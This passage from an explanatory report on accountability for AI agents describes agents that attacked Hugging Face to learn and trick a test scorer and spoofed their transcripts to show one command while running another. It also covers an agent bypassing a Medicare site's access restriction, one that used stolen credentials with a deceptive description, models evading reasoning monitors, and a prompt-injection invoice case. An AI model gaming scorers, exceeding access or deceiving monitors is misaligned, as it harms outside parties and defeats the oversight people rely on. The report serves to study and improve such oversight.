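The two August reports give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The researchers had an AI agent classify the motives that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each attacker, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and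 solutions or transcripts in about 30%.

The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so their conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The motive matters because keeping solutions off the internet would not deter an agent that was looking for the scorer.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, though OpenAI had no such check, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". They could not rule out subtler changes.

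OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the outside researchers received, and neither report states whether they do. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete entries. The researchers thought it unlikely that any had done so.

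The agents that read the transcripts were another source of error, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

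They also could not rerun the research model to see what it would do, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They never learned why a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and its safeguards and handling of the incident were out of scope. It could remove non-public information from the published text, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that, when negotiating the text, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including a study of whether particular training had caused the behaviour, could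 take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents and found an earlier one. On 18 June 2026, in an internal test, it had given an agent a research question about public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get figures from a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

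OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said that the company's response was "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days after that date, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days later, 92 days after it took place.

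Part of the delay in the last nine days came from OpenAI emailing a public address for reporting security problems, where nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the site offline that evening.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A company might reasonably want to avoid raising a false alarm, but the delay also postponed the best available check on OpenAI's account, which was to compare it with Services Australia's own logs. Only the agency could make that comparison. If it had kept its logs for only 60 days, they would have been gone before the email arrived.

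Even after the email, the government relied heavily on OpenAI's account. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's email had said almost the same thing. Services Australia was still checking its logs that day to see whether the agent had done anything else. A reader of the briefing could easily have mistaken OpenAI's claim for a finding of the government's own investigation.

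The committee had the same difficulty. In Bovens's terms, it was the forum and OpenAI the actor, and it could question Kwon in public. But it knew about the breach only because OpenAI had reported it. The agency had logs of the intrusion but no reason to read them, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* records that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

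OpenAI had not read its own records either. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The search goes back to November 2025 and probably will not find everything, because it depends on models detecting misconduct in old records.

Monitoring an agent while it works is much faster. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

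### Whether stated reasoning shows the real cause

Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The Replit agent, by contrast, gave its explanation afterwards, when a user questioned it. But a chain of thought is still the model's own account, and it can leave out what determined the answer.

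Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. A complaints agent might likewise cite the returns policy for a decision it made because a customer threatened to post a bad review.

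The problem may be getting worse. In 2025, OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper that called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that tests of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning could be monitored compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

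OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, which a shop would not normally tell its refund agent to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but if Astra did break one, its reasoning would be less likely to reveal it.

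The Hugging Face investigation shows why such reasoning is still worth keeping. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts later showed that many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed this. Wijk and colleagues could also compare the reasoning with what the agents did next and the messages they sent.

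Reasoning that incriminates an agent is usually better evidence than reasoning that clears it. If an agent writes that an action is forbidden and other records show that it then took the action, an innocent explanation is hard to find. The Anthropic experiment suggests that an agent's reasoning proves little when it mentions nothing wrong.

An investigator can use an agent's reasoning to decide where to look, even when the reasoning proves little. If the bank's complaints agent wrote that it had searched for the call recording, the head of complaints could check the telephone system's search log to see whether it had, and whether it had used the right customer's name.

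## Human approval and what reviewers miss

The head of complaints can check the telephone system's log only after the bank has refused the customer. To catch a mistake earlier, a firm can have a person approve each decision before it takes effect, but that person may approve it without looking at the evidence. In March 2023 ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

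### Cigna's batch denials

The doctors were using PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a much simpler system than an AI agent. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses each one is covered for. When a claim arrives after the treatment, software compares it with the list. If the two don't match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, because many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

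Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals would take about 100 hours. An internal spreadsheet attributed 121,000 refusals in January and February 2022 to a single doctor.

The same doctor signed the letter refusing to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency that can lead to osteoporosis if untreated. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor himself and was unusually persistent. Cigna estimated that only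 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let its doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't keep anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California in July 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors approved a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the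 claim.

The two sides partly disagree about what a review is. A doctor who only has to confirm that a diagnosis code is missing from a list doesn't need the patient's file, but she probably does if the health plan promises her medical judgment. Judge Dale Drozd let the members argue that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the terms of their plans. Courthouse News reports that he found a conflict between the plan's plain language and a process in which "a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the members' description of the process was true.

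The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed other parts of the case. The members could not claim the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six also could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters. They replied that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this. Like Castleton in the Horizon case, they needed to know what had happened inside a system that their opponent controlled.

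Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the remaining members asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, filings about the class would continue until March 2027. The court has not decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

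### Missing evidence and unread evidence

The complaints desk manager had only two lines of text about the coffee machine. Van Terheyden's medical record existed and persuaded the outside doctor who read it, but if the former employees are right, the doctor who signed the first refusal never opened it.

Fuller records would help the manager but not the doctor, who needs more time, fewer cases or a reason to look.

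Checking whether the doctor consulted the file would require a record of whether she opened it and how long it stayed open. Such a record could rule out that she read the file but couldn't confirm it, since she might have opened it and looked away. Reading the file is also not always enough, since the second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still reached the wrong answer.

### How many decisions one person can review

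Suppose a bank asks one employee to approve 300 of its agent's complaint decisions in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. That is enough time to compare a refund with an order, but not to listen to the ten-minute telephone call in the dispute over the £84 in card fees. If 30 of the cases need ten minutes each, she would have to identify them and spend five hours on them, leaving 40 seconds for each of the other 270.

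If every case needed ten minutes, she could review only 48 in a day. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, G would be 300 and H would be 48. At the speed ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, she would finish all 300 in six minutes.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how firms get into this position. Each additional automated decision costs very little, but each disputed one may need individual attention. The article suggests asking which forms of accountability would grow if a firm used an AI system a hundred times as much. If the bank's agent handled a hundred times as many complaints and the bank hired no one else, the employee would have 0.96 seconds for each, slightly less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent.

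Hiring enough reviewers may cost more than the decisions are worth. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If an individual review cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change would have saved money only if the reviews were very quick.

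Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended this as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to refuse. He said reviewing each one by hand would add administrative expense to medicine. He has a point about cost, since a $300 review of a $135 claim wastes money that could pay for care. But Cigna could also have saved that money by continuing to pay the claims. A firm that cannot afford to have a doctor examine each refusal should not treat a doctor's signature as evidence that the refusal was examined.

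### An invoice file that looks harmless

Reviewers with enough time can still approve the wrong thing if the screen does not show them what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

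Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To see that she should refuse, the user has to connect three facts: she allowed totals only, the agent copied the full rows, and those rows are in this file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which a step that is permitted by itself completes something the user has forbidden. A request to send the file to a stranger would be easier to catch because the stranger's address would be on the screen.

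### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen affects approval decisions. They assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were legitimate and six broke the user's instructions. The requests concerned email and calendars, online documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step workflow.

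The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

The last screen contained the same facts as the third but arranged them to show what approving would do. In the invoice case, it showed the user's restriction word for word, and the exact transfer next to the file's history. Just above the buttons was a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer could open the log entries behind this statement. The screen did not label the action a violation, so she still had to compare the action with the restriction.

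| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
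| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the first screen and the last. Giving people the information accounted for 22.5 points of the fall, and organising it accounted for the other 8.3. Volunteers using the plainest screen could not see the evidence against unsafe requests, so many of those who approved them may not have been careless.

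The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. After allowing for differences between volunteers and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Their 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The last screen may therefore be no better than the log. They give no interval for the improvement from the plainest screen to the log, but it was nearly three times as large, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

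The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, not professional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it, meaning they did not publicly commit to it before seeing the results. They do not say whether they assigned people to the screens at random.

Time pressure does not explain the mistakes. The bank's employee could make 300 decisions in a little over three hours at the median time of 38.6 seconds with the full log. The volunteers approved almost a third of the unsafe requests even though they could have taken longer.

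### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which must be far more than most firms see. Suppose only three of the bank employee's 300 daily requests are unsafe, and she makes mistakes at the same rates as the volunteers. With the plainest screen, she would approve between one and two unsafe requests a day and wrongly reject about 25 of the 297 legitimate ones. With the last screen, she would approve fewer than one unsafe request a day but wrongly reject about 42.

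The better screen would thus stop roughly one more unsafe request a day and block about 17 more legitimate ones. The bank should accept the delay to legitimate requests if the unsafe one is an £18,600 payment to a fraudster, but may prefer to let the unsafe one through if it is a £12 refund.

An employee who meets only three unsafe requests a day may also stop looking for them. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare. They cite earlier research in which people accepted consent notices out of habit and few phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested. Approval fatigue could make the employee less careful by the 250th request than she was at the tenth. The experiment could not measure this because each volunteer made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes.

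### Relying on the summary

The consequence screen works only if its summary is right. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The monitor ignores the agent's account, so "photo checked" would not count as evidence. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six.

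When the testers gave the monitor incomplete records, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with full records. A reviewer who trusted its summary would have had no warning about the violations it missed. In the experiment with people, every summary was correct, so nobody knows how often the volunteers would have noticed a false one.

The consequence screen also did not help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with that screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Thirty decisions are too few to be conclusive, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

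A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues report that in *Overseeing agents without constant oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and others, 2026), a display that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also raised their false confidence. If the bank's employee finds one error quickly, she may assume there are no others.

Hossain and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They asked volunteers how confident they were and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the volunteer was right and 0 if she was wrong. A decision made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.143 with the consequence screen, 0.164 with the log and 0.210 with the plainest screen. The two results do not necessarily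 conflict, because the displays and tasks were different. A firm that introduces a clearer screen should therefore measure its reviewers' confidence as well as their speed.

### Automation bias in reading knee scans

Even when reviewers look at the evidence themselves, they may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians each looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, both with and without AI help. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias.

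The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all cases. If they had misread 10% of the scans with AI help, automation bias would account for errors on about 4.5% of all scans. The figure also does not show that they would have done better without the AI, which may have prevented more errors than it caused.

These clinicians had medical training and the scan itself. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors consulted much less. The study suggests that a firm cannot rely on a reviewer to catch an agent's mistakes just because she has the evidence on her screen. She may do better if she records her own answer before seeing the agent's, but this takes longer and the study did not test it.

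### What an acceptance rate can show

Coding agents often ask a developer for permission before they run a command or change a file. Suppose the developers at a software firm accept 97% of these requests. If 97% of the requests are sound, a perfect reviewer would accept the same share, so we can't conclude from the rate alone that the developers are clicking "yes" without reading.

Two developers with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in how many unsafe requests they catch. In a hypothetical example, each receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unsafe, and each accepts 970. The first rejects 18 of the unsafe requests and 12 sound ones. The second rejects one unsafe request and 29 sound ones, which is hardly better than rejecting 3% of the requests at random. The firm can tell the developers apart only if it knows which requests were unsafe.

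| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Unsafe requests accepted | 2 of 20 (10%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Sound requests rejected | 12 of 980 (1.2%) | 29 of 980 (3.0%) |

One way to measure how often developers accept unsafe requests is to plant some among the real ones, in a system where accepting them does no harm, and count how many each developer accepts. The test needs many planted requests because, by the rule of three, a developer who rejects all 20 could still be accepting as many as 15% of such requests in general. The planted requests also need to resemble real ones, since a developer might reject every command to delete a database and still approve the invoice file.

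The firm could also ask an experienced colleague to reinvestigate a random sample of accepted requests without seeing the original decision. This would reveal real mistakes, but unsafe requests are rare, so the sample might have to be large, as with the closed money-laundering alerts.

Timing is useful evidence when someone approves something faster than anyone could read it. A developer who accepts a 400-line change in two seconds has not read it. Approving a command that lists the files in a folder in two seconds proves nothing, because the command can be read in that time. It would be more telling if she spent the same two seconds on both, or never opened a log she was required to open. If the 1.2-second average is accurate, it is strong evidence against Cigna's process, because nobody can read a patient's file in that time, but it does not show which refusals were wrong.

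If a developer accepts many unsafe requests, the firm still has to find out why. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed. The firm could test for this by giving the developer the same kinds of request with the full log. If she then rejects the unsafe ones, the interface was the problem. If she still accepts them, she may have too little time, too little training or too much trust in the agent. The firm can test whether time is the problem by giving her fewer requests.

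## What the law expects of managers and firms

If a bank's reviewer keeps approving an agent's mistakes and customers lose money, a regulator may ask whether her managers did enough to prevent it. UK financial regulators judge a senior manager by the steps she took. European Union law puts more weight on evidence. It requires some AI systems to keep logs and makes claims against a product's manufacturer easier for an injured person to prove.

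### The reasonable steps test

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms. Banks must set out which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, approve these managers and can fine or ban them. The nominated officer who decides whether to report the florist is usually one of these managers. The head of complaints may not be, and if she isn't, a more senior colleague answers for her department. The regime doesn't cover the online shop that refunded the coffee machine because the shop is not a financial firm.

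To hold a senior manager liable for her firm's breach of a rule under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must prove that the breach occurred and that she was responsible for the activity concerned. It must also prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Suppose the bank's agent rejected the complaint about £84 in card fees without looking for the call recording, so the bank failed to investigate competently. The regulator would not have to show that the senior manager knew about the complaint. It would ask what she had done about the agent: whether anyone tested it on old complaints before it went live, whether anyone rechecked a sample of its refusals, and how she reacted when the ombudsman began to overturn them. If she had dealt with this properly, she would probably pass the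 test even though the bank had failed the customer. The regulator could reach that decision without anyone finding out what the adviser had said on the call.

After the financial crisis, Parliament passed a 2013 Act that put the burden of proof on senior managers. A senior manager whose bank broke a rule would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversed burden, which never took effect.

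The reversed burden had some merit, since the manager knows best what she did and would have had a strong reason to keep records. But a manager who lacked the evidence would have lost, as Castleton did in the Horizon case. Under the present rule, the regulator must prove its case, so missing evidence can work in her favour. She cannot rely on this too heavily, since a regulator could argue that a reasonable manager would have kept a record of how the agent reached its decisions.

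The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming colleagues in charge of IT or risk. In its view, each manager may have to answer for AI tools in her own part of the business.

### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's assurance

The PRA applied the reasonable steps standard in a case involving a technology supplier in April 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. In 2018 TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. SABIS, owned by TSB's Spanish parent at the time, Banco Sabadell, built and operated the platform. After the move many customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The FCA and the PRA fined TSB itself £48.65 million in 2022.

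SABIS had assured TSB that it was ready to run the platform. The PRA found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB obtained enough evidence to support that assurance, or that it kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the work. SABIS depended heavily on subcontractors, so it could not be ready unless they were. Abarca's breach was failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing adequately. He settled, so his fine was reduced by 30% and no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

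Abarca was better placed than most people in an accountability gap because he was senior enough to demand evidence before the move. A manager who buys an AI agent is in a similar position before she signs the contract. If the vendor says the agent decides 98% of complaints correctly, she can ask which complaints it was tested on, who decided the right answers and what the other 2% had in common. She can also have her own staff run it on complaints the bank has already investigated.

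The comparison with TSB is weaker once the agent is in use. TSB's move was a single event with months of preparation, while an agent may make thousands of small decisions a week. Nobody could reasonably expect a senior manager to verify "photo checked" in every file. But the PRA also criticised the lack of continuing assessment, which suggests one round of testing before launch would not be enough, particularly if the vendor later changes the model.

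### From approving to observing

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to a consultation, reports that respondents said financial firms' existing governance and the senior managers rules were sufficient to address the risks of AI. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 legal experts were asking the FCA to fill gaps that could leave senior managers answering for AI failures.

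The House of Commons Treasury Committee took up the same complaint that month. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the Committee asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. It wanted the guidance to explain how much assurance a senior manager needs about the AI her firm uses.

Sheldon Mills's July review for the FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), sets out five roles for the manager, from operator to observer, as an agent does more. The last column of the table below applies them to the £84 complaint.

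| Person's role | What the AI does | In the complaint about card fees |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task | The agent summarises the account terms, and an employee does the rest |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | The employee and the agent investigate and draft the reply together |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | The agent investigates and asks the employee how to treat an unclear promise |
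| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | The agent writes the refusal, and the employee approves it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | The agent sends the refusal, and the employee watches the overall figures |

An approver's name is on each decision, even if she never opened the file. An observer makes no individual decisions, so the bank can hold her to account only for the limits she set and how she monitored the results. Mills finds that accountability becomes "harder to trace" towards the observer end of the spectrum, especially where models change over time or firms depend on outside providers. If an agent starts refusing valid complaints in June, the cause could be a limit the observer set in January, a vendor update in May, or both.

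Mills nevertheless recommends keeping the Senior Managers Regime. No firm that contributed to the review argued for a different model of accountability, although many were working out how to comply with the current one as they automated more. Mills expects firms to rely more on automation for routine, reversible tasks and to apply stronger controls to valuable or consequential ones. The review warns that oversight weakens when human reviewers have too much work or too little information, and says firms must decide what these reviewers should see and how to record their challenges.

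Most firms do not seem close to the observer's role. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers only firms that chose to answer, so the share of firms using agents across the sector may be lower.

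### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The FCA responded to the Treasury Committee on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. The collection has 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

One firm used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints, then tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. The National Law Review reports that the consumers found it clearer. Such a test helps show whether customers understand a refusal, but not whether the refusal is right. A persuasive letter might even discourage a customer with a good case from going to the ombudsman.

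Other examples deal with oversight and documentation. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. The warnings about OpenAI's agents that never reached its leaders are a more serious case of the same weakness. The FCA also found firms with incomplete documentation because they had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. By contrast, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review each proposed use before deployment.

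The FCA is sceptical of human review as a remedy. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warnings that a human check can give a firm false comfort and turn into box-ticking. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm should consider changing the model or how it is used if people often have to step in to prevent bad results. These concerns fit the approval experiment, in which volunteers with the full log still accepted almost a third of the unsafe requests.

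The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their area from the design stage. They do not have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge how their staff use AI. The FCA also noticed that some firms relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, as TSB had done with SABIS.

The publication does not seem to answer the Treasury Committee's question about assurance. A manager can learn from it what would count against her, but not how much checking would be enough. According to law firms' accounts, the FCA does not say how many closed alerts a bank should recheck, how long it should keep an agent's log, or what a vendor must disclose before a manager can rely on its product. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations". The FCA can reply that the right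 amount of checking depends on the use, since a wrong £12 refund matters far less than a missed money launderer, and that firms would treat any fixed number as a box to tick. But it could have worked through one example in detail without turning it into a rule.

The FCA has been more definite about reporting. Firms must already tell it about major incidents, and according to Legal 500, this duty will also cover serious AI failures and near misses. For example, a bank might have to report that an employee stopped an agent from sending a large payment to a fraudster. But a firm can only report failures it knows about, so the florist's wrongly closed alert would go unreported.

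### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its most detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define "agent", so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply. The paper adds that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the system. The company that trained the model, the vendor that built the agent and a bank that uses it may all have different duties.

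Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months (Article 19). Deployers have a similar duty for the logs they control (Article 26). Financial firms must keep the logs with the other records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

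These articles would only partly solve the problem of evidence that nobody recorded. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it does not list what each entry must contain. A log might therefore show that an agent opened a customer's photograph without preserving the photograph. Six months may also be too short to keep a log, because an investigator might ask about a decision a year later. If only the vendor controls the log, the vendor has the duty to keep it, so the bank would need to secure access in its contract.

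Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bauer stresses that having a person present is not enough. The European Commission took a similar view of the classification rules in draft guidelines. Putting a person between the system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

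Bauer doubts that anyone outside a firm can verify a reviewer's ability to catch mistakes, because a regulator sees only that the firm assigned and trained someone. This is too pessimistic. The firm could plant unsafe requests and count how many the reviewer accepts, which would give the regulator direct evidence. But a firm may prefer to submit a training certificate instead.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they now take effect on 2 August 2028.

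### Which agents count as high-risk

Even after those dates, the duties will not apply to most agents that settle complaints or make payments. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it is high-risk only if it helps make credit or insurance decisions. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk if it also assesses whether people are creditworthy. On this reading, the agents that refunded the coffee machine, refused the £84 complaint and prepared the £18,600 payment are not high-risk. If the bank's customer had complained about a refused loan and the agent had reassessed her credit, that agent would probably be high-risk.

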